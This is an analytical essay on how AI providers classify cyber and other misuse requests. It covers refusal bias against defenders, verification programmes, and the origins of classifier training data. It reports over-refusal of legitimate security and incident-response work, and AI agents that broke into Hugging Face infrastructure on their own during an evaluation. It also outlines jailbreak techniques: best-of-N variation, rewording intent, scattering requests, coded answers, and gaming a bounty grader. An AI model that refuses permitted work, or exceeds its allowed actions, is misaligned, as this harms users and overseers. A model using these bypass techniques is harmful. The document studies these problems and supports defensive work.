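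In the example, the prior odds that a sender is an attacker are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose the operator finds something in one sender's account that is 20 times more common among attackers than among defenders, such as a payment card that a banned account also used. The odds become 20 to 19. The probability rises from 5% to 20/39, or about 51%, so the sender is still almost as likely to be a defender as an attacker.

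The operator's gain depends on how common the evidence is. If 60% of the attackers' accounts and 3% of the defenders' accounts have it, the ratio is 20. Blocking only the accounts with that evidence stops 3 of the 5 attackers and lets about 92 of the 95 defenders keep working.

A second piece of evidence with the same ratio would raise the odds to 400 to 19, or a probability of about 95%, provided it is independent of the first. Two signs of the same fact, such as a new account and a short conversation history, should count only once.

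The rule also explains where a figure like 5% might come from. If 100 conversations in a million are malicious, the odds that a given conversation is malicious are 1 to 9,999 before anyone reads it. A request has to be about 526 times as common in malicious conversations as in benign ones for 5% of the conversations containing it to be malicious. If it is only 20 times as common, that share is about 0.2%.

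### What a stated purpose is worth

An operator who asks users why they want something only gets more text from the same person. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that attackers can easily fabricate any context they supply in a chat. If attackers claim to have permission as often as defenders do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the user is an attacker.

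Some models have even refused requests more often when they included such claims. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that included a statement of authorisation, such as that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the prompts without one. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

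People may mention permission mainly when they are asking for something risky, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses inconsistently will accept some refused prompts on a second try even with unchanged wording. The models are also old, and the study measured their refusals, which can differ from the decisions of a separate classifier.

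Every user in the study was a defender, so the study can't show how often attackers claim to have permission. If attackers do so more often than defenders, treating the claim as mildly suspicious is correct on average, even though it is unfair to honest testers.

A user who announces a plan to steal something gives strong evidence of bad intent, because defenders rarely say they plan to steal. A stated purpose can therefore help an operator catch careless attackers, but it is much less useful for clearing honest users.

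### Judging what the answer would enable

Another approach is to stop guessing at intent and ask what the model's answer would let someone do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
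- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

One of their examples starts with a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. They rate this as a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user adds "write an exploit for them", the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploit against them, the model is doing nearly all of the attack. The rating rises with each step and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the user is honest.

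The experts who rated the requests ignored stated intent, partly for consistency, because three leading models had refused a request to copy password files from cloud storage and delete the logs, then complied when only the preamble changed. Ignoring the preamble removes this inconsistency, but it also discards evidence when a user admits to a malicious purpose. The fifth property restores some evidence about the sender, since a request that defenders almost never make is more likely to come from an attacker.

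In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on 430 software vulnerabilities. They asked models to explain each flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. They counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept could be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, giving higher ratings to those that left an attacker less work to do. Ratings of 3 and 4 counted as risky.

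To test the ratings, Saebo and colleagues gave AI agents a proof of concept and asked for an exploit. When the proof of concept was rated 4, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. When it was rated 3, the agent succeeded on 17 of 24 tasks, compared with 14 without it. On the same 24 tasks, MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 18 with the proof of concept and 11 without it. The ratings seem to track how useful an answer is to an attacker, although DeepSeek's gain of three tasks at rating 3 is small.

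Most of the ten models tested were poor at telling risky requests from safe ones. Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests. Attackers refused by a closed model can therefore often use an open-weight one instead.

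Even a model with a perfect score on this benchmark would refuse a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, because the label "risky" applies to the answer regardless of who asks for it. Judging content lets an operator choose which requests to block for everyone, but it doesn't distinguish between an attacker and a defender who send the same request.

### Anthropic's four cyber categories

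The rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers are a detailed example of this choice. Anthropic sorts requests by the balance between what they offer attackers and what they offer defenders:

| Category | Examples | Reason for the category | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Software that wipes data; tampering with power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the harm is extreme | Block |
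| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; gaining higher privileges on a system | Security professionals do this work daily, but it imitates real attacks | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
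| Benign use | Analysing logs; responding to incidents; taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic's classifiers can't tell who has authorisation, so the company chose to block the second category to stop the 5 attackers, even though this also turns away the 95 defenders. The block does not imply that users in this category are malicious.

Even the prohibited category contains some defensive work. For example, security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software to test whether their own systems would detect it. Anthropic forbids this anyway because the technique is common in real attacks and could do a lot of harm.

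The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and low-risk if they could, so some requests should change category when a competitor releases a stronger model. This distinction is also hard to learn, because a classifier may have to judge a request to scan code before anyone knows which flaws the code contains.

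Under these rules, the classification of the payroll email for a phishing test still depends on what the sender plans to do with it. It could count as security awareness training (benign), phishing that delivers malware (prohibited) or fraud outside the classifiers' scope.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. On Fable 5, flagged cyber requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes flag benign requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a company representative called the approach "deliberately more conservative".

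Security researchers complained within a day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security group said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to Opus. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine incident response and forensic work.

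Suiche suspected that the classifiers reacted to keywords. The experiment with competition prompts suggests that the older models, at least, may have reacted to more than that. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Predictions based only on whether a prompt contained words like "exploit" or a claim of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning had an AUC of 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to how closely a prompt resembled harmful ones, and defensive work resembles attacks in more than its vocabulary.

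Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief read this as a false positive rate of about 5% and said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in his company's tests. Both findings can be true because Anthropic's figure covers all users and counts correct flags as well as false ones. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted 90% of those, only 3.6% of all sessions would be affected, but security professionals would find the model almost unusable.

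On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards by prompting Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CyberScoop reported that the jailbreak claims had alarmed the administration.

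Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier also flagged more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

#### The case for a safety margin

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said it had deliberately made the safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

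A wide margin is meant to reduce missed attacks and also to limit what jailbreaks achieve. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the classifier's blocking threshold. With a wide margin, these jailbreaks yield only answers that were blocked out of caution, and the most dangerous answers stay blocked.

The company also compared its decision with keeping such a capable model from the public. Most users never ask about exploits, and strict classifiers let them have the model sooner. Sending a flagged request to Opus 4.8 inconveniences a user less than refusing it. Despite his complaint, Suiche thought it better to catch too many people at launch and relax the safeguards later.

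Critics argue that the margin burdens the people who protect everybody else's systems. It may also stop few serious attackers. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", because well-funded attackers would keep testing until they found a way past.

The right size for the margin depends on what an attacker would gain from Fable 5 that other tools don't provide. If the gain is large, a few prevented attacks could justify thousands of interrupted sessions. The Amazon report is evidence that some requests within the margin offered no such gain. But it is only one case, and Anthropic describes it as near the boundary, where the least dangerous requests are.

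The episode also suggests why a company might choose too wide a margin. One reported miss contributed to the model being suspended for almost three weeks, whereas the false alarms led to complaints but no suspension.

#### The later changes

Anthropic narrowed the cyber safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards. The model could now search for software vulnerabilities. Requests to do penetration testing, write exploits, or scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to weaker models.

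Part of the improvement therefore came from a policy change. A classifier that no longer has to block vulnerability searches will interrupt fewer people even if it is no better at recognising harm. Anthropic acknowledges this but does not say how much of the 60% each change explains. Like the 85% figure for biology, the 60% does not measure missed attacks.

### Refusals during a real breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first tried to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from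 the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

The company concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the disclosure received more attention than the breach. Talos, Cisco's security research group, called the problem a "safety penalty" for defenders and urged security teams to have an unrestricted local model ready. Hugging Face gave similar advice, but said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

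The attackers had no such restrictions. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model the attackers were using. In November, Saebo and colleagues identified them as internal OpenAI agents acting on their own during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The case is strong evidence that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence for the limit on inferring intent. Someone who submits a record of past commands and asks for a timeline has not sent the same text as someone who asks for those commands to be run. A better classifier could learn the difference, perhaps from more examples of forensic work labelled as benign. Under Anthropic's published rules, log analysis and incident response are both benign, so blocking them would count as a mistake even by a cautious company's standards. (Hugging Face did not name the providers.)

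An intruder might still submit a log to find out what the defenders had noticed. But far more defenders than intruders have a reason to analyse 17,000 events after a breach, so without other evidence, the request probably comes from a defender, which favours allowing it.

### Verifying who the user is

When attackers and defenders make exactly the same request, an operator needs evidence about the person making it. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and unlocking particular categories for users who prove who they are. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still described such schemes as hypothetical. By the time Fable 5 launched, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running them for security professionals.

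The odds rule shows why verification can be powerful. In the example of 5 attackers and 95 defenders, suppose that 60% of defenders but only 1% of attackers would pass a check. On average, 57 defenders and 0.05 attackers would pass, so the verified defenders could get help, and the chance that a verified user is malicious would be about 0.1%. But the unverified group would contain 38 defenders and about 5 attackers, so the chance that an unverified user is malicious would rise from 5% to 11.5%. Defenders who can't or won't verify would look more suspicious even though their behavior hasn't changed.

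Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels of access as of October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, with delays |
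| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with US government involvement in the review | None |

Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Verifying that someone is a professional tester doesn't prove that a particular test is authorized, because a certified tester can still attack a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic therefore asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the classifier can't check whether a particular request belongs to an approved test.

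Attackers can also steal a verified account and use the trust attached to it. To reduce that risk, the programme requires multi-factor authentication. Until stricter rules begin in December, it also requires access keys to be replaced at least every seven days.

#### What verification costs users

Individuals applying for Defense access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Independent researchers can't get Red Team access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and can supply a client reference or similar evidence from the past twelve months. These requirements favour established companies, since a new firm might have to wait even if it does the same work.

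According to an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic might also turn an organisation away because of the legal environment in which it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Wybitul raises a similar concern about certificates that are not available worldwide, and suggests manual approval for people who cannot obtain them.

Verification also reduces privacy because it links a real name to a record of sensitive requests. Wybitul says this creates risks of surveillance and information leakage. Anthropic's programme requires the company to retain users' data unless they have an exemption.

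Wybitul argues that verification is still a clear improvement if operators require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as before, or verify and get an answer. This holds as long as the operator doesn't start refusing more requests because verification is available.

Extending verification to requests that are currently allowed would burden users more. In biology, Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every query related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of all queries. That share is small partly because most people never ask about pathogens, but researchers who study them would face the requirement all the time.

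### Judging accounts and series of requests

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary. Wybitul gives the example of someone who wants to modify a virus so that it evades the immune system. A model would refuse a direct request for help, but might answer a series of textbook questions about which features of viral proteins antibodies recognise. Linder and colleagues accept that this weakens their framework, which rates one request at a time, and say that operators need additional controls that assess requests together.

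Combining requests can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose an account sends ten requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely as a benign user to send. If the requests were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024. If 100 in a million accounts are malicious, the probability that this one is malicious would rise from 0.01% to about 9%.

Real requests depend on one another. A penetration tester who scans a network will probably ask about exploits next, just as an attacker would. A series of requests therefore separates attackers from ordinary users better than it separates them from penetration testers. To tell attackers from penetration testers, the operator needs other evidence, such as whether an account is targeting many apparently unconnected organisations.

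Some patterns appear only across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The full set is unmistakably an attack, even though any single variation might look like a failed attempt. Similarly, Anthropic says its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by analysing many requests together. Other campaigns are spread over several accounts, which analysing a single conversation could not reveal.

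#### Storing data to find patterns

Comparing requests over time requires storing them. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it had previously discarded. It said it would use the data only for safety, log every time a person accessed it, and delete almost everything after 30 days. Anthropic can also study the data to find and reduce false positives, which helps defenders.

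Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period without explaining why that period should be 30 days. A shorter period would intrude less on privacy, but a longer one would catch slower attackers, who can otherwise spread out their work so that only part of it falls within any 30-day period.

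Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of them have strict rules on who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores their data can also require them to notify all their customers and change contracts.

The system that Anthropic developed in response lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses the traffic and sends any warnings to the business, whose staff investigate them. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The system entered public beta on November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

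This arrangement protects privacy better but moves the work of reviewing warnings to the customer. It suits cases in which an employee misuses the model or someone steals a company's login details, because the company wants to know about the misuse. If the company itself were behind the attack, the warning would go to the attackers. Anthropic's description of the system doesn't include a recall or false positive rate, so it is hard to judge how many attacks the system finds that a classifier reading single requests would miss.

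## Where training examples come from

The malicious requests used to train classifiers vary with their writers' goals. A fraudster wants a scam that works, someone competing for a prize wants a grader to accept an answer, and a researcher wants a prompt that everyone agrees is harmful. A classifier learns from whichever of these requests its developers could find.

| Source of malicious examples | Who writes them | What the writer gains | What the text looks like | What is missing |
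|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research datasets | Researchers, often with a model's help | A clear test of whether models refuse | One blunt sentence | Disguise, context, later messages |
| Paid red-teaming | Contractors and prize hunters | Money for each success | Elaborate attempts at a few set questions | Any use for the answer |
| Public hacking games | Anonymous players | The next level | Short tricks aimed at one target | Harmful requests |
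| Text generated from a policy | A language model | Nothing, though developers discard text that doesn't fit | Fluent requests that match a rule | Whatever the rules omit |
| Ordinary users' logs | The public | An answer they want | Everyday tasks, questions and chat | Enough malicious cases |
| Banned accounts | Attackers the company caught | Success in a real operation | Work on that operation | Attackers nobody caught |

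### Prompts written by researchers

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, is one of the most widely used research datasets. It first appeared in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced an automated way to jailbreak models. According to that paper's appendix, the researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed an uncensored model five of them, chosen at random, and asked it for ten more. Most of AdvBench therefore seems to be that model's variations on the original 50, although a later review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), describes the prompts as hand-curated.

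That origin may explain some of the faults that Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found in AdvBench and a second dataset, *HarmBench* (2024). Golchin and Wetter, who work at Labelbox, a company that sells labelled data, listed the most frequent words and phrases in the two datasets. They found that overtly criminal wording was overrepresented, including "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft", a phrase that people planning identity theft have little reason to use.

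They also measured repetition by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing every pair, on a scale where 1 means the lists match. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to at least one other. Over 11% still had a match at 0.99, which makes them almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts having a near-duplicate at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a maths set of the same size.

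Some of the similarity among AdvBench prompts comes from shared openings, since many ask for a tutorial or a set of instructions. Golchin and Wetter chose a similarity measure meant to limit that effect, and the duplicates they show also share a harmful aim.

Repetition also weakens tests. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a random 80% of AdvBench and tests it on the rest. If a test prompt has one near-copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. On average, at least 36% of the test prompts (80% of the 45% that have near-copies) would have a near-copy in training, so the classifier could score well on them by remembering those copies.

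Golchin and Wetter also found that models which refused nearly all of the original prompts usually complied when the same harmful aims were put in less incriminating language. They conclude that the datasets don't represent real attacks. Their evidence about real attackers is weaker than their direct evidence of repetition, because they relied on general descriptions of attacks from earlier research and did not compare the prompts with messages that attackers had sent.

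Both datasets were built to test whether models refuse, and blunt wording is useful for that. If a model refuses a plain request for malware but complies when a jailbreak is added, the jailbreak must have made the difference. People are also unlikely to dispute the label on an obviously criminal request. Part of the fault therefore lies with those who reuse the prompts to train or score classifiers.

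Such reuse is common. Fomin's collection contains both datasets. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists 520 harmful training prompts under a name that matches AdvBench's. *INSEP* still drew harmful training data from both datasets in November 2026, although it aimed to stop people from removing a model's refusals, not to detect misuse.

Repetition in AdvBench also distorts refusal tests. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of the 520 prompts remained. A model that refuses all 520 has therefore been tested on far fewer distinct prompts.

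### Paid red-teamers and players of hacking games

Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They write far more inventive prompts than those in AdvBench, but they write them to meet the criteria of whoever awards the prize, so the prompts may not resemble those of malicious users.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large programme in which Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks that got past its first generation of classifiers. The company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected content, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as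 much as one from a model without safeguards.

Some participants satisfied the grader by rewording a question until it sounded harmless, and others by drawing out answers so long that they matched many items on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best entries had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. A classifier trained on those "successful" attacks would partly learn what earned a high score from the grader.

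Paid programmes also produce many failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's later system received about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, and that only one revealed a high-risk weakness. That is roughly 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations or automated. This gives a large number of examples, but all of them target the same eight questions.

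People who try to bypass a model's safeguards for a prize have no use for the answer once the grader has accepted it. Unlike attackers, they don't need to buy equipment, fix a failed step or sell what they stole. Their data is therefore useful for learning how people get past safeguards, but developers can learn little from it about an attacker's other requests.

Some training examples come from hacking games, which have narrow goals. Mosscap and Gandalf, two games from the security company Lakera, challenge players to make a chatbot reveal a password. Mosscap alone has produced about 224,000 attempts across eight levels. In Microsoft's LLMail challenge, players write emails containing instructions meant to hijack an AI email assistant. The players invent a wide range of tricks at almost no cost to researchers. But the text contains few requests that would be dangerous outside the game, because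 nothing real is at stake.

Games produce so much text that they can dominate a dataset. Based on the sizes Fomin lists, these three games supply about 41% of the malicious examples in that collection, even though Fomin capped most datasets, including Mosscap and LLMail, at about 10,000 examples. AdvBench and HarmBench together supply less than 2%. An average score over that collection therefore mostly measures how well a classifier detects tricks.

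### Text generated from a written policy

A developer who can't find examples of a harm can ask a model to write them. Anthropic relied heavily on this method for both generations of its classifiers. Its researchers call the written policy a constitution, and Sharma and colleagues describe how they turned one into training data:

1. The team writes a list of harmful categories, such as producing chemical weapons, and a list of harmless ones, such as school chemistry.
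2. A model trained to be helpful, without training to refuse, writes requests that cover the categories. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. A second model call removes any refusals that the first model produced by accident.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and placing them inside known jailbreaks.
5. The team adds a separate pool of harmless requests.

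For some classifiers, a model also read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including attacks spread over several messages.

The method is fast because developers can generate new examples when the policy changes, without waiting for anyone to attempt the newly banned activity. Each example also comes with a label, because the developer asked for a harmful or harmless case under a particular rule.

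Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the data generated from the harmless list, keeping the separate pool of harmless requests in both cases. Including that data improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, even though harmless examples contain no attacks. This is because the team sets its thresholds by how many harmless requests the classifier flags. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold for the same number of false alarms, and so catch more attacks.

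#### Gaps that the data inherits

If no rule covers a harm, neither the training data nor a test set generated from the same rules will contain it.

Labels written for a narrow policy can be wrong for other classifiers. The harmless list for Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier includes creating ransomware, hacking into hospitals and planning a school shooting. The classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons, and without such examples it might flag every kind of crime. But if another team reused these examples with their "harmless" labels to train a general misuse classifier, that classifier would learn to let ransomware requests through.

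The rules also affect how difficult the examples are. Most of the harmless chemistry categories concern everyday products, school lessons or basic industrial processes. The resulting classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. The shortage of advanced examples could also contribute, but they didn't test the effect of adding more.

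Vague boundaries between benign and forbidden requests also make training labels noisy. Sharma and colleagues left the model-written attacks out of the chemical weapons classifier's training data for this reason, because the examples meant to be benign were too close to the forbidden categories. They also warn that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

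A model asked to write a request that breaks a certain rule tends to produce a complete and relevant one, whereas a real user may misspell the key word, paste in half a document or change the subject. Developers can vary the style by using more models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 models, each of which was given a definition of a risk and wrote risky examples paired with similar but harmless ones. This should reduce the influence of any one model's habits, but all 74 started from the same definitions, so a risk missing from the definitions would still be missing from the data.

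Classifiers trained this way can also miss attacks for reasons other than their data. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the first generation by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model answer in coded language. They made such attacks harder by having a single classifier read the request and answer together, while still training it on the same kind of generated data. They suggest that examples closer to real traffic could also improve future classifiers.

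### Logs of ordinary users

Real traffic avoids the problem of invented style if it comes from the right kind of service. Before chatbots became popular, researchers mostly trained detectors of harmful text on social media posts. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that these posts are a poor substitute for chatbot traffic, because people on social media usually state their views, while chatbot users ask questions or give instructions. A user can politely ask a chatbot to write a hateful post, so the request itself may contain no hateful language.

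Lin and colleagues collected 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They labelled each one as toxic or not and marked the jailbreaks separately. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages. Google's Perspective, a tool for scoring online comments, caught 2.7% at its recommended threshold.

The ToxicChat paper trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested it on messages from ToxicChat. After training on a mixture of six older datasets, the model caught 37.2% of the toxic messages and 5.1% of the jailbreaks. After training on half of ToxicChat, it caught 68.7% and 83.5%, with higher precision as well. Of the six older datasets, the best by F1 was ConvAbuse, which consists of conversations with earlier AI systems, and this supports the idea that the type of text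 matters. The comparison favours ToxicChat, though, because its training and test messages were collected in the same two weeks and labelled by the same annotators.

Logs contain few malicious examples. In ToxicChat, 7.1% of the messages were toxic and 1.75% (about 180) were jailbreaks. At that rate, collecting 1,000 jailbreaks would require labelling about 57,000 messages. *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxicity in 2.9% of the user messages in its own collection of chatbot conversations, and in 3.08% and 6.05% of those in two other collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

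Toxicity also differs from misuse because it includes insults and sexual content and can leave out a polite request for malware. If only 100 conversations in a million are malicious, as in the earlier illustration, a sample the size of ToxicChat would contain about one malicious conversation.

Developers can save effort by using an existing classifier to choose which messages people label. Lin and colleagues used Perspective to set aside 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages as non-toxic because they scored below a very low threshold. In a trial, this missed only one in 48 toxic messages. They also used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that the annotators had overlooked. A new kind of attack could still get past both tools and enter the training data as a benign example.

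### Records of banned accounts

Records of accounts a company has banned come closest to showing what attackers actually write. The people using these accounts wanted to carry out a real fraud or break-in, and the records can include dull preparatory requests that would not win a prize.

But these records contain only the attackers who were caught. Suppose that 100 attackers write bluntly and 100 disguise their requests, and that the company's existing classifier catches 90 of the blunt ones and 10 of the disguised ones. Blunt attackers would make up 90% of the company's records but only half of all attackers. A new classifier trained on those records would probably also miss many disguised requests. Cases that reach the company in other ways, such as reports from victims or the police, can partly correct this imbalance.

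Outside researchers rarely have the choice, because companies usually publish descriptions of such cases and keep the conversations private. Companies have good reason to withhold them, since they can contain victims' personal details and working attack code. As a result, most public work on misuse classifiers depends on the other five sources.

### Origins that disappear when datasets are merged

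Real labelled data is scarce, unbalanced and often under licences that forbid commercial use, as *GuardNet* (2026) notes, so most developers combine data from several sources. The number of datasets in such a mixture is a poor measure of how varied it is.

Huang and colleagues built a training collection of about 200,000 examples from dozens of public datasets. About 104,000 of the examples are harmful, and 70,000 of those come from one dataset, WildJailbreak. Language models wrote most of WildJailbreak. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that WildJailbreak's makers took jailbreak tactics that real users had tried, then had GPT-4 and Mixtral write versions of each harmful request using two to seven of those tactics.

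AdvBench, by contrast, makes up only about 0.5% of the harmful examples in the same collection, so its repetitive prompts probably have little influence there. (The collection also includes StrongREJECT, a test set of 313 prompts, 25 of which come directly from AdvBench.)

Descriptions of provenance can be misleading. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) say they took potentially harmful prompts from real-world interactions, unlike datasets that use synthetic prompts. But one of their four sources is AART, which stands for AI-assisted red-teaming. They had a practical reason to avoid some synthetic data, because GPT-4 generated 85% of the training portion of WildGuardMix, a large competing dataset, and this restricts its commercial use. Licensing can therefore determine what a classifier learns before anyone considers which attacks matter.

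The origin of some training examples is not recorded. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) accounts for its 464,092 training examples in more detail than most. About 5,300 were generated with a language model for the project. Another 38,000 or so are marked as synthetic in the datasets they came from, but the documentation doesn't name the models that generated them.

Developers can prevent much of this by recording who or what wrote each example, what the writer was trying to achieve, and which policy the original label followed. A team merging Anthropic's chemistry data could then at least find the ransomware requests marked "harmless".

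### Where benign examples come from

Benign examples often get less attention than malicious ones, perhaps because harmless text is easy to find. But a classifier learns to distinguish malicious examples from benign ones, so the choice of benign examples affects both false alarms and missed detections.

| Source of benign examples | Who writes them | Why they write | What the text looks like | What is missing |
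|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office emails | Company staff | To do their jobs | Messages to colleagues | Requests to a model |
| Trivia, maths and exams | Question writers and models | To test knowledge | Short questions with a correct answer | Sensitive subjects and long tasks |
| Commissioned requests | Contractors | For pay | Plausible chatbot tasks | Most specialist work |
| Ordinary traffic | The public | To get help | Coding, homework, letters, chat | Enough examples from rare professions |
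| Generated near misses | Language models | To follow an instruction | Harmless requests that sound alarming | The details of real jobs |
| Defenders' requests | Security staff and students | To protect a system | Questions about exploits and malware | Public availability |

Most public collections draw on the first two rows. Fomin's benign sources include 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron and about 20,000 examples from Dolly and OpenOrca, two general collections of instructions. Huang and colleagues' harmless examples are largely trivia, maths, science exams and reading questions. They also include programming problems and medical reasoning, but no dataset devoted to security work.

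With such data, a classifier can do well in training by separating crime from everything else people usually talk about. If the word "exploit" appears in hundreds of malicious examples and almost no benign ones, treating it as a sign of malice will lower the training error. An administrator who asks how to patch an exploit then looks suspicious, because nothing in the benign data resembles the question. (Classifiers can also pick up on the formatting and style of whole datasets, a separate problem.)

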